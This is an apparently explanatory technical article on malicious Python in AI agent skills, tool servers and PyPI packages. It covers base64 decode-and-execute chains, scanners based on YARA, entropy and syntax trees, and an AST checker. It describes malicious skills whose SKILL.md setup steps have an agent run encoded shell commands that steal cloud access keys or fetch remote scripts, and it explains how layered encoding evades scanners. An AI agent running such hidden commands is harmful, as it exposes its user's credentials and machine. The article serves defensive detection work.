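# Obfuscated Python in AI agent tools: base64 payloads, dynamic execution and the limits of syntax-tree scanning

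## Agent tools and how Python runs their code

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files and calling other services. People extend agents with tools published by strangers, and many of these tools contain Python. A small share of that Python is malicious. Attackers often obfuscate it, rewriting the code so that it does the same thing but is harder to read or to match against known patterns. One common form of obfuscation stores the payload, the part of the program that does the harm, as text in base64 (an encoding that anyone can reverse) and turns it back into code only at run time. Scanners try to find such code before it runs, and many do so by examining the syntax tree, a structured form of the source that Python itself builds before running it.

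### Skills, tool servers and packages

An agent skill is a folder containing an instruction file, SKILL.md, and often scripts. An agent loads the skill to gain an ability such as filling in PDF forms. Anthropic launched skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. More than 70 agent platforms, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, had adopted it by the time Anthropic published *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). SKILL.md starts with a short header giving the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. Agent Skills' *Specification* reserves the `scripts/` subfolder for executable code and lists Python, Bash and JavaScript as common languages for it.

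Most skills have no scripts. *Inside the Skill Market*, a 2026 survey of skills for software engineering, found executable code in 13.6% of them. Where there are scripts, they can be mostly Python. In the library of 163 skills that *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes, 527 of the 651 files under `scripts/` are Python. But a skill without scripts can still cause code to run. In the software engineering survey, 79.3% of the skills spell out commands in SKILL.md, and an agent that follows the instructions will execute them. A scanner that opens only `.py` files therefore misses part of the code.

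Anyone with a public repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site, can publish a skill, sometimes without meaning to. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) explains that SkillsMP, a very large index, scrapes skills from open-source repositories, whereas the directory skills.sh lists only those that developers add themselves. Large companies also publish skills. *@skills* (2026) counts 138 official skills from Amazon's cloud division, 92 from Google and 379 in Anthropic's plugin collections.

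A tool server gives an agent functions to call, while a skill gives it instructions to read. The usual standard for tool servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic also started. The application that hosts the agent opens one client for each server, and the server offers tools, data and prompt templates through that client. According to the official description of MCP, a server can be a local process or a remote service. A remote server's code runs on someone else's machine, while a local server runs on the user's machine as a subprocess launched by the client. Cantina, a security company, treats this part of the specification, the launching of a subprocess, as the core of the risk. There were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*.

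A Python package is a bundle of modules that other programs can import. Python's installer, pip, downloads packages by default from the official repository, the Python Package Index (PyPI). Packages come in two formats. A source distribution holds source code and build instructions, and the user's machine builds the package before installing it. A wheel is a pre-built archive that pip only has to unpack. Packages and agent tools overlap, since a skill's scripts may need packages from PyPI and a local MCP server may itself be distributed as a package.

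Code that runs locally normally has the rights of the person who started the agent. It can read that person's files, including saved passwords and access keys, and open network connections. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a study of 98,380 skills from two community registries, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that installing a skill typically grants it full user privileges with little scrutiny. They contrast skills with MCP, whose code they describe as running on separately administered servers, but that contrast holds only for remote servers.

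Some precautions look stronger than they are. Developers often install packages into a virtual environment, a private copy of Python's package folders. This prevents version clashes, but the environment shares the machine's file system and network, so security researchers at Cisco Talos do not count it as containment. The skill format also has an experimental header field, `allowed-tools`, where the skill's own author lists the tools it may use without further approval.

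### When the code runs

Installing a skill does not run its code, but installing a package can. The table lists the main places where Python code can sit and the event that starts it. The rows on packages follow Cisco Talos.

| Where the code sits | What starts it |
|---|---|
| `setup.py` in a source distribution | pip installs the package, or merely downloads it |
| A `.pth` file or `sitecustomize.py` in the package folder | Python starts, for any purpose, in that environment |
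| `__init__.py` in a package | A program imports the package or a module inside it |
| `__main__.py` in a package | Someone runs the package with `python -m` |
| A file under `scripts/` in a skill | The agent runs the file during a task |

The `setup.py` file in the first row is an ordinary Python program that runs as part of the build, so a developer who uses pip to download a source distribution just to inspect it may already have run its code. A wheel has no build step on the user's machine, which removes this way for code to run but leaves the next three. `.pth` files exist to list extra folders for Python to search, but they can also contain one-line programs, which Python runs every time it starts. Attackers used this method when they compromised litellm, a widely used library for calling language models.

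Importing a module is a more common way to run code. When a program imports a module, Python executes the module's top-level statements in order. A function definition is also a statement, but executing it only creates the function, and the body doesn't run until something calls it. Code at the top level of a package's `__init__.py` therefore runs when someone else's program imports the package, even if that program never calls any of the package's functions.

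Skills load in stages. At the start of a session, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill. If a request matches a description, the agent reads the rest of SKILL.md, and it opens or runs the scripts only when the task calls for them. Attackers can easily reuse malicious package code in skills. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares a PyPI package, pyconau-funtimes, with a skill that poses as a calculator. Both give an attacker a command line on the victim's machine, using code that is functionally identical except for the attacker's address. The code runs from `setup.py` when the package is installed, and from `scripts/calculate.py` when the agent uses the calculator.

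The delay gives defenders time to scan a skill after copying its folder and before first using it. But the scan covers only the folder's contents. Of 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from public sources, 86.3% named a trustworthy-looking prerequisite for the agent to install, and the harmful program usually came with that prerequisite.

### The size of the marketplaces

*Skill-Composer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 SkillsMP indexed over 4 million SKILL.md files, SkillNet over 500,000 skills and ClawHub, the registry of the OpenClaw agent, over 85,000. Liu and colleagues had found 73,193 when they crawled SkillsMP that January. ClawHub grew more slowly, but *After the Party* (2026) reports that its number of visible skills nearly doubled within 91 days in the first half of 2026.

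These totals measure different things. In October, Anthropic counted 1 million skills published and nearly 280 million installed. Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, the front page of skills.sh, shows the figure 1,522,971, apparently its number of listings. SkillsMP counts files, and people copy skills freely. Gao and colleagues matched 3,709 skills in GitHub projects to originals on skills.sh, and 70.3% of the matches were nearly word for word. They also found one archive of 8,187 skills. Four million files probably contain far fewer distinct skills.

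There are also many publishers. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) sampled 6,309 listings from the middle range of popularity on SkillsMP and ClawHub and found 2,392 publishers. Use is much more concentrated. *After the Party* found that the top tenth of skills on ClawHub received 46.93% of all downloads.

Nobody reads this much code by hand, so automatic scanners do most of the checking. In January 2026, neither registry in the study by Liu and colleagues enforced any central vetting. Marketplaces have since adopted review rules, but each has its own, and Chen and colleagues point out that a marketplace record does not show the user who published a skill or what it may do once installed.

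### From source text to execution

Python does not execute source text directly. It translates the text in several steps, and a scanner can look at the result of any of them. Take a complete program of one line:

```python
print("hi")  # greet the user
```

The first step, tokenising, cuts the text into its smallest meaningful pieces. Here they are the name `print`, an opening parenthesis, the string `"hi"` and a closing parenthesis. Later steps don't use the comment or the spacing.

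Next, the parser arranges the tokens into an abstract syntax tree (AST), or syntax tree for short, which records how the pieces belong together. Slightly simplified, the tree for this line is:

```
Module
  Expression statement
    Call
      function:  Name 'print'
      argument:  Constant 'hi'
```

A program that examines this tree can find exactly the calls to a function named `print`, whereas a text search for the word would also match comments and strings that contain it. Using single instead of double quotation marks doesn't change the tree, and neither does adding a line break inside the parentheses.

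From the tree, the compiler produces bytecode, a list of simple instructions for Python's interpreter. Details vary between versions of CPython, the standard implementation, but the core of the list is:

```
LOAD_NAME    print
LOAD_CONST   'hi'
CALL         1
```

The interpreter then carries out the instructions in order. It looks up the object that the name `print` refers to at that moment, loads the string, and calls the object with the string as its one argument. The tree contains the name `print`, not the function behind it. Because Python looks up the name only during execution, an earlier line can change which object gets called.

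Python parses and compiles a whole script or imported module before it executes the first statement. For imported modules, it usually also saves the bytecode in a folder named `__pycache__` so that the next import can skip parsing and compiling.

Three built-in functions let a running program go back to the beginning of this path with a string of its own. `compile` takes source text and returns bytecode, wrapped in what Python calls a code object, without running it. `eval` takes a single expression, runs it and returns its value, so `eval("2 + 3")` gives 5. `exec` takes any number of statements and runs them. Both `eval` and `exec` also accept a code object that `compile` made earlier. Running code that exists only as data until run time goes by the name of dynamic execution. A harmless case takes two lines:

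```python
text = "print('hi')"
exec(text)
```

The syntax tree of this program contains one call, to `exec`. It contains no call to `print`, because `print('hi')` appears in it only as a string constant. Python processes that string as code only when the interpreter reaches the second line. It then tokenises the string, parses it into a second tree, compiles that tree and runs the result. The second tree exists in memory while the program runs and is not in any file that a scanner could open beforehand.

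A reader can see the string in this example, but the argument of `exec` can also come from a file, a web address or a calculation. The source then contains no readable copy of the code that will run. None of this is suspicious in itself. Python's standard library uses `exec` to write routine methods for data classes, and template engines use it to turn page templates into fast code. A scanner that treated every `exec` as an attack would therefore flag a lot of legitimate software.

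### Static and dynamic analysis

Static analysis examines a program without running it, for example by searching its text for suspicious words or inspecting its syntax tree or bytecode. Dynamic analysis runs the program, usually in a sandbox (an isolated environment where it can do no lasting damage), and records what it does.

Liu and colleagues first scanned 98,380 skills statically, searching scripts for 14 patterns, including base64 text and calls to `exec`, and having a language model read the instruction files. They then ran each of the 4,287 skills this scan flagged in an isolated container planted with fake passwords and keys, and logged its network traffic and file access. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously, and the researchers confirmed 157 as malicious after reading their code and logs by hand. The static scan alone could not have determined which skills were malicious, because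 a script that reads an access key from the computer's settings may be stealing it or may need it to log in. Running all 98,380 would have taken far more machine time, and a run shows only what the program does on that occasion.

Three measures describe how well a scanner does. Recall is the share of malicious items that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. Suppose that a scanner checks 1,000 skills, 20 of them malicious, with these invented results:

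| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Recall is 18 out of 20, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. But precision is only 18 out of 67, or about 27%, so nearly three out of four alarms are false.

A scanner's precision depends on how rare malicious items are. The benchmark that Guo and colleagues built holds 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. On it, a hypothetical scanner with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would reach a precision of about 95%. On the 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected, if the 157 they confirmed were the only malicious ones, the same scanner would raise about 141 correct alarms and 4,911 false ones, a precision of just under 3%.

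## How base64 and exec hide a payload from string matching

Attackers often store code for `exec` in base64, an encoding designed to carry arbitrary bytes through systems that accept only plain text. Email programs use base64 for attachments, and web pages use it for small embedded images. Python's `base64` module follows the specification in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006).

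### Encoding a payload by hand

Base64 has 64 symbols, each standing for a number from 0 to 63. The capital letters stand for 0 to 25, the small letters for 26 to 51, the digits for 52 to 61, `+` for 62 and `/` for 63. Six bits are enough to write any of these numbers. Since a byte has eight bits, the encoder takes three bytes at a time, 24 bits in all, and cuts them into four groups of six. For the first three characters of `print("hi")`, the work looks like this:

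```
characters   p         r         i
bytes        01110000  01110010  01101001
regrouped    011100  000111  001001  101001
values       28      7       9       41
symbols      c       H       J       p
```

The whole payload has 11 bytes, so the encoder repeats this for two more groups of three and then has two bytes left over.

| Input | Values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| `pri` | 28, 7, 9, 41 | `cHJp` |
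| `nt(` | 27, 39, 16, 40 | `bnQo` |
| `"hi` | 8, 38, 33, 41 | `Imhp` |
| `")` | 8, 34, 36 | `Iik=` |

The two bytes in the last row supply only 16 bits. The encoder adds two zero bits to fill a third symbol and writes `=` in the fourth place, which keeps the length a multiple of four. With one byte left over, it would write two symbols and two equals signs.

The result is `cHJpbnQoImhpIik=`. Neither `print` nor `hi` appears in it, and the letters of `print` have no fixed counterparts. For example, `H` combines the last two bits of `p` with the first four bits of `r`. Every three bytes become four characters, so a long payload grows by a third.

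Decoding reverses the steps: look up each symbol's number, join the bits and cut them into bytes again. Python can do this in one call and run the result in another:

```python
import base64
text = base64.b64decode("cHJpbnQoImhpIik=").decode()
exec(text)
```

The second line recovers the 11 original bytes and turns them into a string. The third passes that string to Python's parser, and the program prints `hi`, just as the readable version did. Decoding data and then running the result as code is called a decode-and-execute chain.

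### Encoding, compression and encryption

Base64 needs no key, so anyone can decode it. Josefsson warns that it hides passwords from the eye but provides no "computational confidentiality", and that people have revealed passwords by sharing logs because they thought the encoding protected them. This hardly matters to an attacker, whose aim is to get past a scanner that doesn't decode and a reader who is skimming.

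Compression shortens data by storing repeated passages only once and, like base64, needs no key. Its output includes many unprintable bytes, so an attacker who compresses a payload will usually then encode it in base64 to fit it into a source file.

Encryption needs a key, and a program meant to run on a stranger's machine has to get that key from somewhere. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (Ryan, Ifti and colleagues, 2025) reproduces code from malicious packages that encrypt their payload with Fernet, a scheme from a popular Python cryptography library. In these examples the key is in the same statement as the encrypted text, so anyone who has the file can decrypt the payload. The encryption still hides the payload from string matching, and an automatic tool must support the scheme to decrypt it. If the program fetched the key from a server instead, the file alone would not be enough to recover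 the payload.

Fernet messages can also be recognized by their first six characters. Each message starts with a fixed version number and a time stamp and is encoded in a variant of base64, so current messages all begin with `gAAAAA`, including the ones that Ryan and colleagues print. A scanner can search for this prefix whatever the payload contains.

### Layering

Attackers can apply several of these transformations in turn. Encoding `cHJpbnQoImhpIik=` a second time gives `Y0hKcGJuUW9JbWhwSWlrPQ==`, which a program has to decode twice before it can run the code. In general, a program must undo the transformations in reverse order. Each decoded layer can also contain the code that decodes the next one, in which case a scanner that decodes once finds only another decoder.

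The PyPI package raw-tool hid its code in a base64 string. *Phony PyPi package imitates known developer* (Suero and Ward, 2022) describes how the security company Snyk found it. The package listed a known open source developer as its author. Its `setup.py` contained little besides the usual package details and one long line that decoded the string and passed the result to `exec`, so anyone who installed the package ran the hidden code.

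The decoded text was a short downloader. It tried up to ten times to connect to the attacker's server and received a block of data, which it in turn decoded from base64, decompressed and passed to `exec`. The data contained Meterpreter, a remote-control program from the Metasploit security testing framework. This let the attacker run any command on the victim's machine. PyPI removed the package quickly.

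Suero and Ward call the first layer trivial to decode, but decoding it reveals only the downloader, because the second layer was never in the package. Snyk had noticed raw-tool by installing it under observation and seeing it contact a suspicious domain.

### Why a rule for the payload's words fails

A string scanner searches a file's text for particular sequences of characters without parsing the code. The simplest scanners search for signatures, which are fixed sequences taken from known malware, such as the address of an attacker's server. Regular expressions are more flexible because each describes a set of strings. The expression `print\s*\(` matches the word `print`, then any amount of white space, then an opening parenthesis, so it finds both `print("hi")` and `print ("hi")`.

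Malware analysts often write such searches as rules for YARA, a program built for the purpose. A rule names some strings and then gives a condition that is true or false of a file. YARA accepts three types of string: sequences of bytes in hexadecimal notation, ordinary text and regular expressions. Here is a rule for the harmless payload:

```
rule prints_hi {
    strings:
        $call = /print\s*\(/
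    condition:
        $call
}
```

The rule matches the readable program but not the three-line base64 version, which does the same thing, because the second file contains none of the text the rule looks for. A longer list of suspicious words wouldn't help, because base64 encodes every word in the payload, including function names, file paths and web addresses.

An analyst who has already seen the encoded payload can use `cHJpbnQoImhpIik=` as a signature. This finds exact copies but fails to match once the payload changes slightly. For example, adding an empty line at the start has no effect on what the code does, but it changes the encoded text to `CnByaW50KCJoaSIp`. The two strings have the same length and differ at every position.

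Defenders can search for the encoded form of a word, look for the decoder instead of the payload, or measure how random a string looks. Each method catches real malware, but relies on a trait that only some malware has.

### Searching for the encoded form of a word

The empty line changed the encoding of `print` because it moved the word by one byte. Base64 encodes bytes in groups of three, so a word can begin at the first, second or third byte of a group. A given word can therefore appear in only three ways in standard base64 text, regardless of the payload's length or other contents.

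| Payload | Encoded text | Trace of `print` |
|---|---|---|
| `print("hi")` | `cHJpbnQoImhpIik=` | `cHJpbn` |
| The same after one empty line | `CnByaW50KCJoaSIp` | `ByaW50` |
| The same after two empty lines | `CgpwcmludCgiaGkiKQ==` | `wcmlud` |

The source code of YARA-X, the newer version of YARA, shows how to compute these fragments. The program encodes the word three times, with zero, one and two filler characters in front. It then removes any symbols at the edges of each result that also contain bits of neighbouring characters. For example, in the first row of the table, the symbol after `cHJpbn` is `Q`, which holds the last four bits of `t` and the first two bits of the parenthesis. A different character after `print` might change that symbol, so the fragment has to stop before it.

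Writing `"print" base64` in a rule makes YARA search for all three fragments, so the rule's author doesn't have to work them out. The feature has existed since version 4.0.0, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Searching for `socket` this way would have worked on the first layer of raw-tool, because the hidden downloader starts by importing Python's `socket` module and the encoded string in `setup.py` contains `NvY2tld`, one of the three fragments for `socket`.

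Short words can cause false matches because their base64 fragments are short enough to appear by chance. A six-symbol fragment has 64⁶ possible values, nearly 69 billion, so a chance match is very unlikely. But a three-byte word leaves only three usable symbols in two of its three possible alignments. A fragment that short would appear about once in every 262,144 positions of random base64 text, and a single large embedded image can easily be longer than that.

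The trimmed edges also caused another kind of false match. VirusTotal's *Text patterns*, part of the YARA-X manual, describes a rule for "This program cannot" that also matched "Dhis program cannow" in YARA 4. The letters T and D differ in a single bit, and in one of the three positions that bit falls in a symbol the search ignores. YARA-X no longer produces this false match, but it does not accept strings shorter than three bytes.

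The method also requires the encoded text to be in one piece. Email standards break base64 into lines of 76 characters, and a six-symbol fragment would cross a line break in about 7% of positions. Many decoders skip line breaks and other characters outside the base64 alphabet, but a text search does not. Josefsson recommends that decoders reject such characters unless another standard allows them, partly because ignoring them can defeat string comparisons.

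The larger limitation is that the fragments only match text encoded once with standard base64. Python's *base64* module can also decode Base16, Base32 and Base85, as well as a variant of base64 for web addresses that replaces `+` and `/`. A rule's author can give YARA a different 64-symbol alphabet, but not a different encoding scheme. If an attacker compresses, encrypts or doubly encodes the payload, the three fragments would appear only by chance. The doubly encoded string in the section on layering contains none of them.

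### Matching the decoder

However many layers there are, some code has to remove the first one, and that code cannot itself be in encoded form. In the three-line example, `b64decode` and `exec` stand in the source as plain text. A rule can look for both:

```
rule decodes_and_runs {
    strings:
        $decoder = "b64decode"
        $runner = /\bexec\s*\(/
    condition:
        $decoder and $runner
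}
```

This rule doesn't depend on what the payload contains. It matches the harmless example, and it would have matched raw-tool, whose `setup.py` contained both words. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for malicious PyPI packages that uses regular expressions of this kind. Some look for the names of Python's base64, Base32, Base16 and Base85 decoders, and others look for hexadecimal text, byte arrays and strings assembled from pieces. The detector gives the match counts to a machine-learning model, so a match alone isn't enough to classify a package as malicious. The model also uses many other measurements, such as the number of calls to each of 215 security-related functions.

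The reason for such caution is that harmless programs often decode base64. A program might use `b64decode` to load an icon and, in an unrelated function, use `exec` to run a template. The rule above would flag this program because it only checks that both words occur in the file and can't check whether the decoded data reaches `exec`. It would also flag a file that mentions both words only in a comment warning against the practice.

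Defenders also can't treat all obfuscated code as malicious, because some companies use tools such as PyArmor to protect their Python from copying. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *PyFEX* that flagging all obfuscated code would therefore produce an unacceptable number of false alarms. Montaruli and colleagues report that PyPI introduced malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. PyPI's maintainers had about 20 minutes a week for this work.

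The rule can also miss a real chain. Python lets a program refer to the same function in several ways, but a text rule does not resolve what a name refers to, so it matches only the spellings its author listed. A rule broad enough to cover every spelling would match even more harmless code. A syntax tree helps with part of this problem because it shows which expression is the argument of which call.

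### Measuring entropy

A scanner can also ignore words altogether and measure how evenly a string uses its characters. English prose uses `e` far more often than `q`, whereas long base64 text spreads its characters more evenly over the alphabet. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. If p(x) is the share of a string's characters that are x, the entropy in bits per character is

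H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all the different characters in the string. A string that repeats a single character has an entropy of 0. If a string has n different characters and uses each equally often, its entropy is log₂ n, the highest value possible with n characters.

In `cHJpbnQoImhpIik=`, the letters `p` and `I` occur twice each and 12 other characters occur once. A character that occurs once makes up 1/16 of the string, and one that occurs twice makes up 1/8. Since log₂ 16 is 4 and log₂ 8 is 3, the entropy is

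H = 12 × (1/16) × 4 + 2 × (1/8) × 3 = 3 + 0.75 = 3.75 bits

The readable text `print("hi")` comes to about 3.10 bits. So the encoding raises the figure but adds no information, because a fixed rule produces the encoded string from the original.

A scanner needs a threshold above which it treats a string as suspicious. Yelp's *detect-secrets*, which looks for passwords and keys accidentally left in source code, uses a default of 4.5 bits for base64 strings. This is between the value for single letters in English prose, a little over 4 bits, and the maximum for very long base64 text, log₂ 64, or 6 bits. The example string, at 3.75 bits, is well below the threshold.

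A string of 16 characters cannot reach the threshold of 4.5 bits, because even if all 16 are different, its entropy is only log₂ 16, or 4 bits. To exceed the threshold, a string must contain at least 23 different characters, since log₂ 22 is about 4.46 and log₂ 23 about 4.52. Many real payloads are long enough to do so. The encoded string in raw-tool, for example, had more than 400 characters. But a shell command that downloads something else can be much shorter. According to the documentation of *detect-secrets*, a lower threshold finds more secrets but also produces more false positives.

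The false positives come from data that is close to random. An embedded image is mostly compressed bytes, and a cryptographic key is random by design. Certificates contain keys and signatures, and people usually store them as base64 text. All of these can score as high as a compressed or encrypted payload, or higher than a payload that is only encoded. Readable Python code consists of ASCII characters, whose bytes all start with a zero bit, so when the code is encoded, the first symbol of each group of four can only be a capital letter or a small letter from `a` to `f`. This unevenness keeps the entropy of encoded code below 6 bits.

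Even a harmless string can reach the maximum entropy of base64 text, 6 bits per character. The base64 alphabet, written out from `A` to `/`, does so because each of its 64 characters occurs once. A program that implements base64 may well contain this string. The entropy depends only on how often each character occurs, so the alphabet scores the same in order as it does shuffled.

Whether entropy reveals a payload also depends on how much text is measured at once. YARA's *Math module* can compute the entropy of an entire file, and an example in its manual uses a threshold of 7 bits. That can make sense for compiled programs, whose bytes can take any of 256 values. A Python file in plain ASCII normally uses fewer than 100 different characters, which limits its entropy to less than 6.65 bits, so it can't reach that threshold. Measuring a large file as a whole can also hide a single unusual string.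 Montaruli and colleagues measure each string separately and give their model four summaries, including the mean and the maximum. The maximum still shows an unusual string in an otherwise ordinary package.

### How common the disguise is

Three recent studies counted encoded text in malicious PyPI packages. They chose their samples differently and did not count the same thing.

Wang and colleagues took 10,920 packages from existing malware collections. Removing 112 that turned out to be harmless, along with packages that duplicated one another's logic, left 2,961. They ran these with PyFEX, their system for exploring a program's possible behaviour, and sorted the results by technique.

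Ryan and colleagues manually reviewed 370 packages chosen at random from a registry of 9,536. They labelled 2,962 occurrences of 47 kinds of suspicious code, which they call indicators. These range from a fake author name to code that steals cryptocurrency wallets. Of the 90,527 lines, 7.1% were malicious, and 86% of the indicators were in `setup.py`.

Montaruli and colleagues ran their detector on 91,949 newly uploaded releases over 37 days in spring 2025. They had set it to flag only about one harmless release in a thousand, and it caught 92 of the 216 malicious packages they knew of.

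| Study | What it counted | Encoding | Run-time code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Packages, out of 2,961 | 1,654 (55.84%) | 2,273 (76.76%) |
| Ryan and colleagues | Indicators, out of 2,962 in 370 packages | 226 | 81 |
| Montaruli and colleagues | Packages, out of 92 caught | 40 | Not reported |

Wang and colleagues also found encryption in 35.79% of packages and compression in 5.64%. Montaruli and colleagues found 40 obfuscated packages in their sample, all of which used base64 or a related encoding. Six also used hexadecimal text, and each of the other techniques appeared in one or two packages.

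The two samples have nearly the same total, but 226 out of 2,962 is a share of indicators, not packages. One package can have many encoding indicators or none, so this doesn't show that 7.6% of packages used encoding. At most, if every encoding indicator came from a different package, 226 of the 370 packages (61%) would have one. This is compatible with the figure from Wang and colleagues.

By the same reasoning, the 81 indicators of run-time execution can come from at most 81 packages, or 22%, which conflicts with the much higher figure of 76.76%. Part of the gap may come from how Wang and colleagues removed duplicates. They compared packages by code structure and call arguments, so two copies of the same malware counted as different if their encoded payloads differed slightly. Families with a readable payload shrank to a single package, while families with a varying encoded payload could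 remain numerous, which would raise the shares of both encoding and `exec`. Running the packages may also have revealed uses of `exec` inside decoded payloads, which people reading the source would not see. The annotators may also have filed some calls under a different heading, since one of their examples of code that runs at installation is a call to `exec` on decoded base64.

The sample of Montaruli and colleagues is also biased, because it contains only packages that the detector caught, and the detector uses signs of obfuscation as evidence. The 124 malicious packages that it missed might well be less obfuscated. Also, 87 of the 92 packages came from 22 campaigns, groups of packages with almost the same code, so a single attacker's habits can shift the share considerably. In an earlier stream from late 2024, the researchers found obfuscation in 66 of 254 malicious packages (26%), and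 most of those 66 used only one technique.

None of the studies reports how many packages contain a complete decode-and-execute chain. The two counts in the first row of the table, 1,654 and 2,273, add up to 966 more than the total of 2,961, so at least 966 packages, about a third, used both encoding and run-time execution. At most 1,654 did. But even a package that does both may not run what it decodes. Malware also uses base64 for other purposes. Ryan and colleagues show a package that encodes the victim's environment variables, which often include access keys, before sending them to the attacker. In an example from Montaruli and colleagues, the decoded text is a shell command and goes to `os.system` instead of `exec`.

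Encoding seems to be common in malicious packages, but at least a large minority seem not to use it. A scanner that looked only for base64 would miss all the malware that isn't obfuscated.

### The shell version in skill instructions

The same disguise works in the commands that a SKILL.md file gives to the agent, because the shell has its own tools for decoding text and running the result. A harmless example takes one line:

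```
echo "ZWNobyBoaQ==" | base64 -d | bash
```

The first part outputs the encoded text, and the second decodes it to `echo hi`. The third part, `bash`, runs the decoded text as a command, so it does the job that `exec` does in Python.

Snyk (2026) found commands of this sort when it scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh in February 2026. After manual review, it confirmed 76 malicious payloads in the skills' instructions. In one pattern, the instructions present the command as a setup step. The decoded text reads the file where Amazon's command-line tools store a user's access keys and sends the contents to the attacker's server. Another skill, posing as a command-line tool for ClawHub, listed an encoded command among its prerequisites. The decoded command downloaded a script from a bare IP address and ran it. Snyk does not report how many of the 76 payloads used base64.

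A rule that looks for `b64decode` and `exec` finds nothing in such a file. Searching for encoded words still works because it doesn't depend on the file type. Snyk's example of a setup command decodes to a call to `curl`, a common download tool, and its encoded text starts with `Y3Vyb`, one of the three strings that `curl` can leave in base64 text. A rule can also match the name of the shell's decoder, `base64`. But ordinary developer instructions also use `base64 -d`, for instance to unpack a certificate or a configuration value, and a text rule can't determine what happens to the output.

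## How a syntax-tree check finds a decode-and-execute chain

A syntax tree puts every argument underneath the call that receives it. When a program passes the result of `b64decode` straight to `exec`, the `b64decode` call therefore sits under the `exec` call. A scanner can search for this arrangement, which a text rule can't check, regardless of how the text looks.

### The tree of a nested chain

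The three-line example fits in a single expression, because `exec` accepts the bytes that `b64decode` returns as well as ordinary strings:

```python
exec(base64.b64decode("cHJpbnQoImhpIik="))
```

Python's standard library has a module named `ast` that parses source text and returns the tree without running the program. For this line, leaving out some minor fields, the tree is:

```
Module
  Expr
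    Call
      func: Name 'exec'
      args:
        Call
          func: Attribute 'b64decode'
            value: Name 'base64'
          args:
            Constant 'cHJpbnQoImhpIik='
```

`Module` is the whole file, and `Expr` marks an expression that stands alone as a statement. The main parts of a `Call` node are `func`, the thing being called, and `args`, the list of values passed to it. A `Name` is a plain identifier such as `exec`. An `Attribute` represents a dot. It stores the word after the dot in the node itself and whatever comes before the dot in a child node called `value`. A `Constant` is a value written out in the source. Statement and expression nodes also carry a line and column number, so a scanner can report their location in the file.

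In the syntax tree, the chain is a `Call` to `exec` with a `Call` to `base64.b64decode` somewhere in its arguments. This pattern doesn't depend on the encoded string, so it matches the chain whatever the payload is.

### A small checker

A checker for this pattern has six steps:

1. Parse the file into a tree.
2. Record each import and any alias, meaning a different name that the program gives to the imported module or function.
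3. Visit each call in the tree.
4. Resolve the name of the called function to its full name.
5. If the function runs code, look through its arguments for decoders.
6. Assign a severity and store the line number.

In Python, this takes about 30 lines:

```python
import ast

RUNNERS = {"exec", "eval", "builtins.exec", "builtins.eval"}
DECODERS = {"base64.b64decode", "base64.b32decode", "zlib.decompress"}

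class ChainFinder(ast.NodeVisitor):
    def __init__(self):
        self.aliases = {}
        self.findings = []

    def visit_Import(self, node):
        for item in node.names:
            if item.asname:
                self.aliases[item.asname] = item.name

    def visit_ImportFrom(self, node):
        for item in node.names:
            self.aliases[item.asname or item.name] = f"{node.module}.{item.name}"

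    def full_name(self, node):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Name):
            return self.aliases.get(node.id, node.id)
        if isinstance(node, ast.Attribute):
            return f"{self.full_name(node.value)}.{node.attr}"
        return "?"

    def visit_Call(self, node):
        if self.full_name(node.func) in RUNNERS:
            inside = {self.full_name(n.func) for arg in node.args
                      for n in ast.walk(arg) if isinstance(n, ast.Call)}
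            severity = "high" if inside & DECODERS else "medium"
            self.findings.append((node.lineno, severity))
        self.generic_visit(node)
```

`NodeVisitor` is a class from the `ast` module that walks a tree from top to bottom. When it reaches a node of type `Call`, it runs the method `visit_Call`, and it handles other node types the same way. The last line, `generic_visit`, continues the walk into the call's arguments, which may contain further calls.

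To resolve a `Name`, `full_name` looks up the identifier in the recorded aliases and returns the original if there is one. For an `Attribute`, it resolves the part before the dot, then adds the part after it. It replaces anything else, such as the result of another call, with a question mark.

To scan a file, a program creates a finder and gives it the parsed source:

```python
finder = ChainFinder()
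finder.visit(ast.parse(source))
print(finder.findings)
```

The first test input is the direct call:

```python
import base64
exec(base64.b64decode("cHJpbnQoImhpIik="))
```

The walk starts with the import, which has no alias, so `aliases` stays empty. On line 2 the visitor reaches the outer call. Its `func` is the name `exec`, which resolves to itself and is in `RUNNERS`. The visitor then collects every call inside the arguments and finds one, whose `func` is an `Attribute`. The part before the dot resolves to `base64`, so the full name is `base64.b64decode`, which is in `DECODERS`. The visitor therefore reports a high-severity finding on line 2. The walk continues to the inner call, but `base64.b64decode` does not run code, so there is no further finding.

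In the second input, the module has an alias:

```python
import base64 as b
exec(b.b64decode("cHJpbnQoImhpIik="))
```

The tree differs in two places. The import node has an alias, and the innermost `Name` is `b` instead of `base64`. `visit_Import` stores `b` as an alias for `base64`, so `full_name` returns `base64` when it reaches `b`. The remaining steps are the same as before.

The third input mentions the chain only in a comment:

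```python
# Never write exec(base64.b64decode(text))
print("hi")
```

The text rule that searches for `b64decode` and `exec` would match this file. The syntax tree contains no comment, only a call to `print`, which is not in `RUNNERS`.

| Input | Recorded alias | Outer call | Call inside it | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | None | `exec` | `base64.b64decode` | Line 2, high |
| Import alias | `b` → `base64` | `exec` | `base64.b64decode` | Line 2, high |
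| Comment | None | `print` | None | None |

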